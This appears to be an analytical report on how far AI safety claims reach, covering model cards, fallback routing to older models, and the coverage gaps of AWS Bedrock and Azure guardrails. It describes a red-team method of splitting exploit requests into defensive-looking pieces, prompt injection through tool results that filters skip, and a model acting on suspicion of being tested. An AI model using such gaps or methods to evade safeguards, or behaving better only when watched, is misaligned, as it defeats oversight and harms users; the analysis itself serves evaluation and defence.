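| Reasoning setting | Thinking always on for Fable 5.1, on both the API and claude.ai |
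| Modality | Text output only; separate capability tests for charts, documents and computer use |
| Languages | Seven, for the tests of single messages |
| Active safeguards | Off for cyber capability and conversational safety; on for tests of the safeguards themselves |
| Third-party clouds | No section of results |

The empty row affects many business customers. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic listed Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry as access surfaces, alongside its own app, coding tool and API. That list shows where customers can get the model, but it isn't evidence that anyone ran the safety tests there.

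Even naming the cloud may not be specific enough. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page distinguishes an Anthropic-managed service on Google Cloud from a Google-managed one when it describes where customers can use a faster mode of the company's November model. The two services could easily differ in who runs the filters and who can read the logs, so anyone making a claim about "Fable on Google Cloud" would still need to specify which service they mean.

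### One model, two names

Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted customers can get Mythos. But Anthropic uses "Mythos 5.1" for several different things in the same card, so the name alone doesn't reliably mark the scope of a claim.

| Part of the card | What "Mythos 5.1" refers to |
|---|---|
| Executive summary | The model with more permissive safeguards |
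| Introduction to the evaluations | The model with no safeguards |
| Cyber capability tests | The model on the API with all safeguards off |
| Conversational safety tests | The model on the API without a system prompt |

"More permissive" safeguards are different from no safeguards. A laboratory that gets Mythos through the Life Sciences Verification Program has some domain safeguards relaxed, but others may still apply. Anthropic says the cyber results, obtained with all safeguards off, reflect what approved cybersecurity users have. But when it published the card, its verification programme for those users did not yet include Mythos 5.1.

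The conversational safety chapter is the most confusing. Where Anthropic distinguishes the two names there, "Fable 5.1" means the model on claude.ai with the app's system prompt, and both names refer to tests without the extra production safeguards. The names therefore mark a difference in system prompt rather than the usual difference in classifiers.

For a developer who buys Fable 5.1 through the API and writes a short system prompt, the closest figures are the ones that the chapter's convention assigns to Mythos. The results for "Fable" are mostly better, but they come from an app with instructions that the developer doesn't have. Anthropic also departs from this convention in its table of single-message results, where one row, labelled Fable 5.1, has columns for both the API and claude.ai. The column headings make that table clear, but a sentence quoted from the surrounding text without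 its heading is much easier to misread.

Anthropic has itself confused the two names. Two days after publishing the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it changed "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections and corrected the effort setting given for one benchmark. These corrections were to capability results, but if the people who ran the tests can mislabel a chart, a customer's procurement team is likely to confuse the names too.

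Some results apply to neither product. Anthropic ran its test of covert influence campaigns on a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, which lacks the usual safety restraints. The variant scored in the range associated with Anthropic's higher tier of concern about harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model was trying to persuade were simulated. Testing such a variant is a sensible way to find out what the model could do if someone got past its refusals, but it is a poor guide to what a customer will see.

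Anthropic again describes the November successors, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, as the same underlying model, with strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a long review of the new card, Mowshowitz (2026) writes "Mythos" for both unless the difference is important. This is reasonable for a reviewer interested in the model, but a reader interested in the product has to work out which of the two each statement covers.

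Outside the card, Anthropic's sales page for Fable 5.2 puts results from two models under one name. The page compares five models in a table, and in the column headed "Fable 5.2", the two cybersecurity scores (76.3% and 89.6%) and the protein design score (85.1%) belong to Mythos 5.2. Small labels in the cells disclose this. On the same rows, the column for Opus 5.5 switches to results without safeguards, and the column for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a cybersecurity score for GPT-6 Cyber, which has its own system card. Because every label is there, the table isn't false, but the labels will probably be lost when someone copies the scores into a slide. A Fable customer who expects 89.6% is relying on a score from a configuration they haven't bought.

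### When a different model answers

The customer may not get an answer from Fable, because fallback routing can send a flagged request to an older model.

According to Anthropic, cybersecurity screening on Fable 5.1 starts with a probe that reads the model's internal activity. The probe screens all traffic and escalates whatever looks related to hacking. A separate language model then examines the escalated conversations, and its verdict and the probe's together determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, a blocked request goes to Claude Opus 4.8.

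Fable 5.2 handles flagged requests differently depending on their subject and the product. In most Claude applications, Anthropic sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5. API customers have to configure this fallback themselves. If they don't, a flagged request will probably get a refusal or an error instead of the older model's answer. The same cybersecurity question can therefore get an answer from Opus 4.8 in one product and no answer in another, even though both run "Fable 5.2".

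This changes what a score for the named model measures. If a share *d* of requests goes to the fallback, the safety score of the product is

S = (1 − d) × F + d × B

where *F* is the named model's score on the requests it keeps and *B* is the fallback model's score on the requests it receives. Suppose *F* is 99% and *B* is 90%. If the product diverts 5% of requests, the overall score is 98.55%. If it diverts 95%, the score is 90.45%, and neither model has changed. A published score therefore depends on how often the test's prompts set off the classifier. The prompt-injection tests in the previous section, where Opus 4.8 gave nearly all the answers, were an extreme case of this. Ordinary office work would be near the other end.

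Anthropic also bases a safety claim on fallback. Its classifiers fired consistently across all the cyber capability tests, so it reasons that Fable 5.1 performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks and gives attackers no added help. It therefore reports no cyber capability scores for Fable 5.1. The argument is sound for requests that the classifiers catch, but weaker for two kinds of work that they let through.

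Fable 5.1 itself answers some cybersecurity requests, including work that Anthropic permits and attacks disguised as harmless work. Its safeguards allow anyone to look for vulnerabilities in source code, so Opus 4.8's scores don't apply to those requests. Trajectory Labs, a contractor, spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits out of Fable. In ten sessions, its testers broke a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational, and Fable answered them. Four of those sessions produced a working exploit, always with a second, weaker model supplying the critical steps.

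Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce comparable results unaided. If so, the conclusion that Fable adds nothing may be right even when the classifiers don't trigger. But this is an additional argument that needs its own evidence, and the phrase "nearly identical to Opus 4.8" should be limited to the traffic that Opus 4.8 receives.

When it launched Fable 5, Anthropic reported a low level of misaligned behaviour (such as deception or cooperation with misuse) for Mythos 5, and concluded that Fable 5's level would be similar because the underlying model is the same. That is a good first guess, but it doesn't account for replies that another model writes, and those replies made Fable 5.1's overall conduct slightly worse.

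Fallback also affects capability scores. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that users who got Fable 5 back in July were convinced it had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking firm showed that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. For the 5.1 release, Anthropic published scores for both configurations, and Fable scored 5.1 points below Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. paddo attributes the loss to cyber safeguards firing on tasks unrelated to hacking. On a related science benchmark, Anthropic gives 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2. This gap could be smaller because the classifiers improved or because the benchmark triggers them less often.

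The practice is also spreading to cheaper models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes the first Sonnet model to launch with cyber safeguards and fallbacks like those on the company's most capable models. More claims about a named Claude model will therefore need a note on which model answered.

### Llama 4 Maverick

A well-known mismatch between a tested model and a released one concerned chat performance rather than safeguards. In April 2025 Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots' answers and vote for the better one. The score put Maverick second on the leaderboard, but it came from a different model than the one people could download. Meta's announcement called the tested model an experimental chat version, tuned for conversation.

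LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the entry was a customised model, and LMArena changed its policies. The downloadable version ranked around 32nd when the site tested it.

The score of 1417 was accurate for the model Meta submitted, but Meta overclaimed by using it to promote Maverick in general. The announcement included the words "experimental chat version", so Meta could argue that readers had missed a stated condition. That defence is weak, because nobody could download the version that earned the score, and those words didn't tell readers that the difference was worth about thirty places. The leaderboard measured popularity, so the episode isn't evidence about Maverick's safety, but a refusal rate could be overclaimed in the same way.

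The version evaluated can still differ from the one released simply because it was tested earlier. The evaluation group METR (2026) contributed an outside assessment to the Fable 5.2 card. It dated its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before the launch, and stated that it had worked through the API, with some information from Anthropic. It also identified its snapshot as the one called "Model 3 Early" in another METR report. It mainly concluded that Mythos 5.2 is a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. Because METR gave the date and the snapshot, readers can see that training after September may have widened or narrowed that gap.

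### Cards that grow by addendum

OpenAI covers its range of products in many separate documents. Its *Deployment safety* page lists system cards for GPT-6 Cyber, GPT-Live-1.1 and the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.6. It also lists an addendum for GPT-Rosalind-6 and another, dated 29 October 2026, that updates the card for GPT-6 Luna. One safeguard, a classifier for detecting child sexual abuse material in images, has its own model card.

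Narrow documents make it harder to apply a result to the wrong product. An image generator and a text model fail in different ways, and a single card for both would probably obscure the differences. The disadvantage is that readers have to combine documents. GPT-6.1 Terra, for example, appears as an addendum to the card for GPT-6 Astra. Someone evaluating Terra needs both, and has to work out which of Astra's tests OpenAI reran on Terra and which results it expects to carry over. Astra's 91.5% refusal rate on cyber jailbreaks is only weak evidence about Terra.

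OpenAI also revises existing cards. On 24 April 2026, it updated the GPT-5.5 system card to include the safeguards for the API. This was good practice because the card needed to cover the new deployment path. But the two versions share a title and differ in scope, so a citation without a date could refer to either. The card is also fairly open about a limit in how OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power on each question by working in parallel. OpenAI tested Pro separately only where it thought this setting could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. Most claims about Pro therefore rest on tests of the standard model and a judgement that the difference doesn't matter. That judgement may well be right for social bias, for example, but it would need more support for difficult biology questions, where extra computing power might help most.

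A card's summary can also be broader than the detailed documentation. For Astra, OpenAI states that it added monitoring for misaligned behaviour to all tool-using inference in its external deployment, and it repeats the phrase in a shorter safety overview. The phrase excludes plain conversation, but "all" is hard to reconcile with the monitor's absence from the Chat Completions endpoint. If customers can still use tools on that endpoint with reasoning off, the summary overstates the monitor's coverage. OpenAI could resolve the ambiguity by naming the endpoint in the summary.

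### Cards for models that anyone can download

A developer that releases open weights can't know in advance how the model will be deployed, so the more careful model cards set limits on use. In its Llama 4 model card, Meta lists twelve supported languages and states that it tested image understanding with up to five images at a time. Anyone who goes beyond those limits is responsible for their own testing. Meta also warns developers against deploying the model without further guardrails. The card is clear about what Meta tested but doesn't establish how safe any finished product will be.

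DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models, came closer to measuring that difference. In its 2025 *Nature* paper on the reasoning model R1, it rated the safety of the model itself as moderate, comparable to a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the safety of the model with DeepSeek's external risk-control system as superior. Someone who downloads R1 gets the model without that system, so the moderate rating applies. The paper is more than a year old and newer models have replaced R1, but few documents show so clearly that a developer's own service and its downloadable model need different safety claims.

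Further training is another problem, since a card normally describes the weights as the developer released them. OpenAI's 2025 card for its gpt-oss models is an exception. OpenAI retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and found that it still stayed below the company's "High" capability threshold. That is a useful claim about what a well-equipped attacker could achieve with that model in 2025. But a bank that has retrained the model on customer complaints still has to test for itself whether the model refuses harmful requests.

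### What the cards leave out

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) analysed about 32,000 model cards on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. People filled in the training section most consistently and most often left the limitations, evaluation and environmental impact sections empty. A reader would look for scope in the limitations and evaluation sections. Many of these cards come from small teams or hobbyists, so the finding is weak evidence about a 200-page document from a large company, where the gaps are more specific.

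Deployment paths can differ in data retention. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable data for 30 days for safety monitoring. For customers whose agreements forbid Anthropic to store anything, it is building a system that would run the monitoring inside the customer's own infrastructure. Until that is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with zero retention and without this monitoring. Real-time classifiers don't need stored data and can presumably still run. But a general claim that Anthropic monitors Fable for patterns of abuse doesn't hold for customers with zero retention, and a reader is more likely to learn this under "Data retention" on the product page than from a table of safety scores.

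Anthropic covers internal use mostly in a separate document, its August *Risk Report* (2026). The report assesses harm from the company's own use of its models as well as from customers' use, and has a section on how it covers unreleased models. The Fable 5.1 card lists the parts of the report's argument that have changed, and Anthropic judges that the rest largely still applies. One change is that the evidence is somewhat weaker, because staff had used Mythos 5.1 for less time than Mythos 5. Readers therefore need the August report to see most of the basis for the card's conclusion that the risk from misalignment is low.

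A new product can also depend on an older model. When Fable 5.1 hands a request to Opus 4.8, the relevant cyber results are in the Opus 4.8 card, and Anthropic refers readers there. Opus 4.8 is still part of the newest product, even if customers think of it as superseded, so any weakness found in it later is also a weakness in that product.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the Fable 5.2 card gives little or no estimate of how awareness of being tested changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during its automated behavioural audit, and an AI judge found that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1.

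Whether the model suspects a test is a condition like any other, so it bears on the audit's scope. The results carry over to real use if Mythos 5.2 behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test. If it behaves better when suspicious, they describe a condition that real users may rarely create. The 43% figure doesn't show which is true, because a choice shaped by awareness might have been harmless, such as adding a remark that the scenario looked artificial. Anthropic published the figure, which made the criticism possible.

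Mowshowitz has a different complaint about the card's biology chapter. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 stays below its threshold for replacing rare experts in weapons development. Mowshowitz agrees, but wants to know what result would have crossed the threshold, because without that a reader can't judge how close the model is to it. In the same chapter, Anthropic notes that teams in one exercise had operational problems, some of which came from particular product surfaces and tools. The teams might have got further using the same model through a product that caused fewer problems, so even a finding about raw capability can depend partly on the deployment path.

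### Why developers don't test everything

Developers have good reasons to leave some gaps in their cards. The six access surfaces listed for Opus 4.7, two levels of safeguards and seven languages make 84 combinations. Images, reasoning settings and long conversations would multiply that several times. Anthropic released Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2 within ten weeks, so a complete set of results for one model could easily arrive after its replacement. A 200-page card is also already longer than most buyers will read.

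Developers have reason to withhold some details of a filter, such as its exact threshold or a full list of what it misses, because these would help an attacker more than a customer. They can still disclose that the filter was on during a test without revealing how to bypass it.

When a developer should publish a model card is more debatable. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later. It had explained that it considered the first release experimental. Early results do change, and a rushed card may need corrections, as the one for Fable 5 did. But "experimental" described Google's plans for the model, which people were already using.

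The strongest reason to test fewer deployment paths is that a developer can test the worst case and let it stand for the others. Anthropic gives a similar reason for running its cyber tests on the model without safeguards, saying that the underlying capability is most relevant to its risk assessment. If the model without safeguards can't build a certain weapon, adding filters won't enable it to, so one test covers many paths. For refusals and resistance to attack, this approach works only if no added component makes the system less safe. A classifier that blocks requests meets that condition, but one that hands them to an older model may not, so a developer who uses the second kind has to test the combined system.

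## What do guardrail vendors' claims cover?

A business that builds on someone else's model can add a guardrail, a separate filter that checks what goes into or comes out of the model. Cloud companies and security firms sell guardrails, often advertising a percentage that measures how well the filter judges the material it reads. A buyer also needs to know how much of the traffic the filter reads, which is usually in the technical documentation instead of the advertisement.

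### Three ways to attach a filter

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, rents out models from many developers through a service called Amazon Bedrock. The service's filter, Bedrock Guardrails, can go in three places.

The simplest way to apply a guardrail is for the customer's software to name it in the request to the model. AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works* describes the steps. Bedrock checks the input against all the customer's policies in parallel. If the input breaks one, the user gets a prewritten message and Bedrock discards the model's work. Otherwise, the model answers and Bedrock checks the answer too, then passes it on, masks personal details in it or replaces it. This method covers only requests that name the guardrail, and only the parts that the guardrail reads.

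The customer's software can also call the guardrail separately, through the ApplyGuardrail operation. This call doesn't invoke a model, so it works with models hosted anywhere, including OpenAI's and Google's. But programmers have to add the call at every point where they want a check, and anything they forget to send goes unchecked.

The third place is a gateway, a program through which a company routes its model traffic so that one team can set the rules for everyone. A gateway misses any request that goes around it. Its default settings also determine what the filter receives. Kong's gateway checks only inputs by default, according to its *AI AWS Guardrails Policy*. In the agentgateway product, the request check covers the system prompt, ordinary messages and tool results, but not the arguments the model sends to tools. The Bifrost gateway can connect to Microsoft's filters, but leaves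 both of their prompt-attack detectors off until the customer enables them.

AWS also has a gateway for agents. In June, it announced that guardrails at the gateway can check the inputs of every call to a tool, agent or model behind it, and the outputs of every authorised action (*Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy*, 2026). The feature launched in five regions.

The table compares what the same Bedrock guardrail reads in each place. Converse is Bedrock's standard operation for conversations.

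| Placement | User's message | Tool results | Arguments sent to tools | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in a Converse request | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Called through ApplyGuardrail | If sent | If sent | If sent | If sent |
| Kong gateway, defaults | Yes | Depends on settings | Depends on settings | No |
| agentgateway, defaults | Yes | Yes | No | If the customer adds a response check |
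| AgentCore gateway | If routed through it | If routed through it | If routed through it | If routed through it |

Two companies could both truthfully tell customers that Bedrock Guardrails protects their agents, even if only one uses it to check the web pages its agent reads.

### What the 88% and 99% figures measure

AWS states on its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* product page that Guardrails helps customers block "up to 88%" of harmful multimodal content and identifies correct model responses with "up to 99% accuracy".

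AWS has used an 88% figure for two different measures of Amazon Bedrock Guardrails. In its April 2025 launch post, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enhances generative AI application safety with new capabilities*, AWS said the product detects harmful content with up to 88% accuracy. A year later, in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026), AWS said it blocks up to 88% of harmful content. Accuracy is the share of all items, harmful and harmless, that a filter judges correctly, while a blocking rate is the share of harmful items that it stops. If 50 items in 1,000 are harmful, a filter that lets everything through is 95% accurate and blocks nothing. A filter that blocks 44 of the 50 has a blocking rate of 88%, but it might also block hundreds of harmless items.

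AWS names no test set and gives no false-alarm rate in any of the three places, so a buyer can't tell which measure the figure refers to. The words "up to" also make the figure a maximum. Customers set a strength of none, low, medium or high for each category of harm, and the best score presumably came from one particular setting, so a customer who chooses "low" should expect a lower score.

It is also unclear which version of the filter received the score. AWS periodically updates the models behind the guardrail, and customers get the updates automatically. Yet the advertised figure was the same in April 2025 and April 2026, so either the later versions happened to score the same or AWS kept using the old number. Customers can freeze a guardrail's settings under a version number, but that apparently doesn't freeze its models.

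"Multimodal" here means text and images. AWS's *Block harmful images with content filters* explains that text checking is on by default but customers have to turn image checking on. If they keep the defaults, this filter doesn't check their images, whatever its best score. The image filter accepts PNG and JPEG files of up to 4 MB and doesn't cover images with embedded video. In regions where the feature is in preview, it also leaves out two of the six categories, misconduct and prompt attacks.

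The 99% figure applies to Automated Reasoning checks, a feature AWS released in August 2025. The customer uploads a document such as an HR guideline, Bedrock turns it into logical rules, and the feature tests the model's answers against those rules. It could catch a chatbot that promises staff too many days of leave, for example. The figure doesn't cover harmful content, but because it appears on a page about safety safeguards, a hurried buyer could easily take it for the rate at which the product stops dangerous answers.

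Even for factual errors, the advertised figure may not measure what customers need to know. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) describes up to 99% accuracy "at detecting correct responses", and presents this as assurance about detecting hallucinations. Suppose a chatbot gives 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. A check that recognises 99% of right answers clears 891 of them. It might also clear five wrong answers or fifty, and the customer mostly needs to know how many. If "accuracy" instead means that 99% of the answers the check clears are right, the figure is much more reassuring, but AWS's wording leaves both readings open.

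The product page also has the claim "provably truthful responses", but the proof shows at most that an answer agrees with the rules. If the HR guideline is out of date, or Bedrock turned it into the wrong rules, an answer can pass the check and still be false.

### Endpoints and models that Bedrock Guardrails doesn't cover

In its April 2026 announcement, AWS told administrators that they could enforce guardrails for "all foundation model interactions in Amazon Bedrock" across their organisation. However, according to AWS's *Supported Regions and models for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a guardrail can attach to requests on the bedrock-runtime endpoint but not on the bedrock-mantle endpoint. AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that the two endpoints share one inference engine, so the same model can have a built-in guardrail on bedrock-runtime and none on bedrock-mantle.

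AWS now recommends bedrock-runtime for most new applications. An earlier version of AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* recommended bedrock-mantle, although a table further down the page showed that Guardrails was unavailable on that endpoint. AWS still supports applications on bedrock-mantle and tells their owners that they don't need to change anything, so customers who followed the old advice may still lack Guardrails coverage.

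Some customers have a good reason to stay on bedrock-mantle, because only that endpoint offers tools that run on AWS's side, including web search. Web search also exposes an agent to prompt injection. A customer can still send the user's question and the final answer to ApplyGuardrail, but the pages the model reads in between probably never pass through the customer's software, so the customer can't check them.

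Guardrails may not cover every request even on the right endpoint. The guardrails page lists InvokeModel, Converse and the streaming version of each as the operations that work with a guardrail. The endpoint page also lists Responses, Chat Completions and Messages as interfaces on bedrock-runtime. Either the guardrails page is incomplete or requests through those three interfaces have no built-in guardrail. Before relying on either reading, a customer should send a test message that the guardrail ought to block.

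AWS lists 17 models that don't support guardrails. Nine are embedding models, which turn text or images into numbers for searching, and two are rerankers, which sort search results. None of these produces text for users, so the missing filter matters less. The other six are two speech models, two video models and two text models, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5. One of the video models, TwelveLabs' Pegasus 1.5, replaced a version that did support guardrails, so a routine upgrade would remove the protection.

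Customers will at least notice this gap, because a request that names a guardrail with an unsupported model fails with an error. But the same request succeeds if a programmer deletes the guardrail settings, which is tempting shortly before a launch. AWS's preview guide from January, *Apply cross-account safeguards with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails enforcements* (2026), describes a safer result under organisation-wide enforcement, where calls to unsupported models fail. The guide also warns administrators to leave Automated Reasoning, the feature behind the 99% figure, out of an enforced guardrail because it causes failures. At that stage, a company could not enforce the feature across its accounts.

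AWS's pages contradict each other on image generation. The page on how guardrails work lists image-generation models as unsupported, along with embedding and reranking models. But the list of supported models includes Stability AI's image generators, and the image-filter page has sample code for one of them. The first page's statement is probably out of date, and a buyer who read only that would underestimate what the product covers.

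### What the filter skips inside a request

Even when a request goes through a guardrail, the guardrail may not cover all of it. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* says that its filters don't check the model's reasoning. This matters mainly when the application displays the reasoning, because users can then read unfiltered text.

Tools create a bigger gap. AWS's *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* states that no filter in the guardrail evaluates tool results, tool definitions or the arguments that the model generates for a tool. Suppose an agent handles refunds for a shop, and a customer's email contains a hidden instruction to forward the shop's customer list. The guardrail doesn't evaluate the email, which reaches the model as a tool result, or the customer list, which leaves as a tool argument. It does evaluate the agent's final message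 to the staff, but that message may mention only the refund.

AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK* describes four ways a guardrail around the model alone leaves an agent exposed, including unchecked tool arguments and unchecked outside data. Customers have to build the proposed fix, which uses ApplyGuardrail at three further points in the agent's work.

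Developers can also limit what the guardrail checks by marking part of a message. This avoids false alarms from trusted material, such as a company's own instructions. But once a developer marks any passage, the guardrail skips the unmarked ones, apart from some checks such as word filters. AWS's guidance on system prompts is inconsistent. A table on the Converse page lists system prompts among the content the guardrail evaluates, but a later passage states that the guardrail ignores a system prompt unless the developer marks it.

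Bedrock can report how much of a prompt its guardrail checked in a trace, a diagnostic record that customers can turn on. In AWS's example, a prompt contains an unmarked instruction and a marked request for heavy metal songs, and the trace shows that the guardrail checked 39 of 72 characters, or 54%. A customer could add up these counts to measure coverage across an application, but would first need to find out whether the total includes tool results. If it doesn't, an agent could appear to have full coverage while most of what it reads goes unchecked.

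Marking also weakens central enforcement. One department can mark a harmless sentence and exempt the rest of its input from the organisation's guardrail, unless the administrator sets the input_tags option to "ignore". The January guide recommends that setting, but the sample policy just below the recommendation uses "honor" instead. An administrator who copied the sample would still let departments exempt their input.

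### Streaming and languages

Many chat products stream an answer, showing it piece by piece as the model writes. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two modes. In the default mode, the guardrail scans each piece before the user sees it. In asynchronous mode, users get the text immediately while the guardrail scans it, so they may see harmful text before the guardrail cuts off the rest. Asynchronous mode also can't mask personal information. A customer who switches to it for speed therefore gets weaker protection from the same guardrail.

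Language support in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails depends on the filter and the tier, a setting that selects an older or newer version of some filters. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* lists three languages for the Classic tier (English, French and Spanish) and describes the Standard tier as more robust. *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists more than 80 languages and scripts for the Standard content filters. AWS has tuned and tested the filters for 17 of these, and only tested them for the others. AWS calls guardrails "ineffective" in languages not on the list.

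| Filter | Turkish | Zulu | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content, Standard tier | Supported | Not listed | Tuned and tested |
| Denied topics, Standard tier | Supported | Supported | Tuned and tested |
| Personal information | Not listed | Not listed | Tuned and tested |
| Word filter | Not listed | Not listed | Supported |

A bank with a Turkish chatbot could turn on every filter in this table, but AWS supports only two of them in Turkish. If a customer wrote in Zulu, a filter could recognise the bank's forbidden topics, but AWS doesn't support Zulu for filtering threats or abuse.

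AWS's *Concepts* describes a newer way of calling the filters, an operation named InvokeGuardrailChecks, which accepts only text and returns scores for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal information. It doesn't block anything, so the customer's software has to act on the scores. This suits developers who want to set their own thresholds, but the advertised claim about blocking harmful multimodal content can't apply to this operation.

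### Microsoft's filters on Azure

Microsoft turns its content filters on by default. According to its *Content filtering overview*, they cover all models that Azure sells directly, except audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. The filters rate hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high in severity. According to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, they act by default on content rated medium or high, so content rated low gets through.

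Azure customers can change the filter settings for each deployment. On serverless deployments, where Microsoft runs the machines, they can turn filtering off altogether, and Microsoft offers no filtering for embedding and time-series models. So if a chatbot runs on Azure, filters were probably available, but they may have been off.

Microsoft's guardrails for agents have a gap similar to the one on Bedrock. Microsoft supports checks at four points: the user's input, the call to a tool, the tool's response and the final output. The two tool checks are in preview and work only for applications built as agents on its platform. A customer who connects a model to tools through the ordinary interface doesn't get them.

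Microsoft also documents that if the filter is down or takes too long, the user's request goes through unfiltered. The reply carries the usual success code, so an application that looks only at that code will miss the error message in a separate field showing that the filter didn't run. Microsoft recommends checking for this message. Letting requests through keeps a hospital's chatbot working during an outage, for example, and many customers would choose that. Customers who would rather have no answer than an unfiltered one need software that looks for the error and withholds the reply.

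Azure's streaming works more like AWS's asynchronous mode than AWS's default mode. Azure returns segments as the model completes them and stops when it detects content above the threshold, so a user may already have read the beginning of a bad answer.

### How partial coverage changes a detection rate

Suppose a filter catches 99% of the harmful items it checks, but checks only 70% of traffic. If harmful items are equally common in checked and unchecked traffic, the filter catches 69.3% of them overall (0.70 × 0.99). Out of 1,000 harmful items, 307 get past, and 300 of those never reached the filter. Raising the filter's catch rate to 99.9% would stop about six more, while extending its coverage to 80% of traffic would stop 99 more.

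Harm may not be evenly spread, though. Let *r* be the filter's detection rate, *c* the share of traffic it reads, and *k* how many times more common harmful items are in the unchecked traffic than in the checked traffic. The share of all harmful items that the filter catches is then

D = r × c / (c + k(1 − c))

The table keeps coverage at 70% and gives results for a 99% filter and for one that really does block 88%.

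| Harm in unchecked traffic compared with checked | Caught by a 99% filter | Caught by an 88% filter |
|---|---|---|
| One tenth as common | 94.9% | 84.4% |
| Equally common | 69.3% | 61.6% |
| Three times as common | 43.3% | 38.5% |
| Ten times as common | 18.7% | 16.6% |

In the last row, the 99% filter catches fewer than one in five harmful items. Its advantage over the 88% filter is about two percentage points, down from eleven, so a buyer comparing vendors by their headline rates would be using the less important number.

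Which row applies depends on why the traffic goes unchecked. Azure's filter outages probably happen more or less at random, and few attackers can wait for one, so harm should be about as common in unchecked requests as in checked ones. Embedding requests are likely to be near the top row, since they produce nothing for a user to read. Tool results belong nearer the bottom because prompt injection arrives through them almost by definition. A filter that checks 95% of the refund agent's text could still miss every attack the shop is worried about.

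These percentages cover only what the guardrail catches. The model may still refuse a harmful request on the unchecked path, and an output filter sometimes catches the result of an attack that came in through a tool. For example, the filter can catch an insult that a planted instruction made the agent include in its reply to a customer, but if the instruction makes the agent send a file, the reply may contain nothing to catch.

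### The shared-responsibility reply

Vendors can fairly reply that they document these limits and that customers share responsibility for what they build. Most of the gaps above are known only because AWS and Microsoft published them. The vendor of a general-purpose filter also can't know which tools a shop's agent will use or which languages the shop's customers speak. AWS tells customers to keep testing their guardrails and strongly recommends testing each intended language. It also offers ApplyGuardrail for models and data that the built-in check doesn't cover.

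The reply is convincing where the customer gets a signal, such as an error from an unsupported model or Azure's mark on a response that it didn't filter. It is less convincing for tool results and unsupported languages, where an application can appear to work normally and the customer learns of the gap only by finding the right page of the documentation. That page also has to be correct, and AWS's documentation contradicts itself on image generators and system prompts.

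AWS's proposed fix for tools leaves much to the customer. The sample code labels the text a tool returns as "output" when sending it to the guardrail, so the guardrail applies the customer's output policies. The sample guardrail on the image-filter page sets prompt-attack detection to high for inputs and to none for outputs. A developer who combined the two samples would check web pages returned by a tool for hate speech and violence but not for planted instructions. These are teaching examples and a careful team would adapt them, but customers who need examples are the least likely to notice the missing check.

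In a heading on the product page, AWS also promises a "consistent level of safety across all gen AI applications and models". ApplyGuardrail can check text from any model, so the same filter is available everywhere, but AWS itself says the filter is ineffective in some languages and documents weaker protection in one streaming mode. The heading is therefore an overclaim, even though AWS discloses these limits publicly. The next section covers whether such small print protects a company legally.

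## What happens when an AI safety claim reaches beyond its evidence?

Arguments about the scope of a safety claim often start well before any regulator gets involved. Outsiders test a product and publish a bad result, and the company replies that they tested the wrong deployment path. The company is right in only some of the documented cases.

### The 2026 election test

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a test of seven AI products on voters' questions. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of October's answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact. In 5.9% of answers, the problem could have misled a voter, for example into going to vote on the wrong day. Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer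 in three, Copilot in one in four and ChatGPT in one in ten.

NPR covered the results in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (November 2026). Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The testers said they got comparable results on the web interface.

Anthropic's claims about Claude and elections in 2026 differed in scope. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, describes two of the safeguards specifically for claude.ai. One is a banner that sends people who ask about registration or polling places to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voting guide. The other is a system prompt with instructions on political neutrality. Neither claim covers developers who call the model directly.

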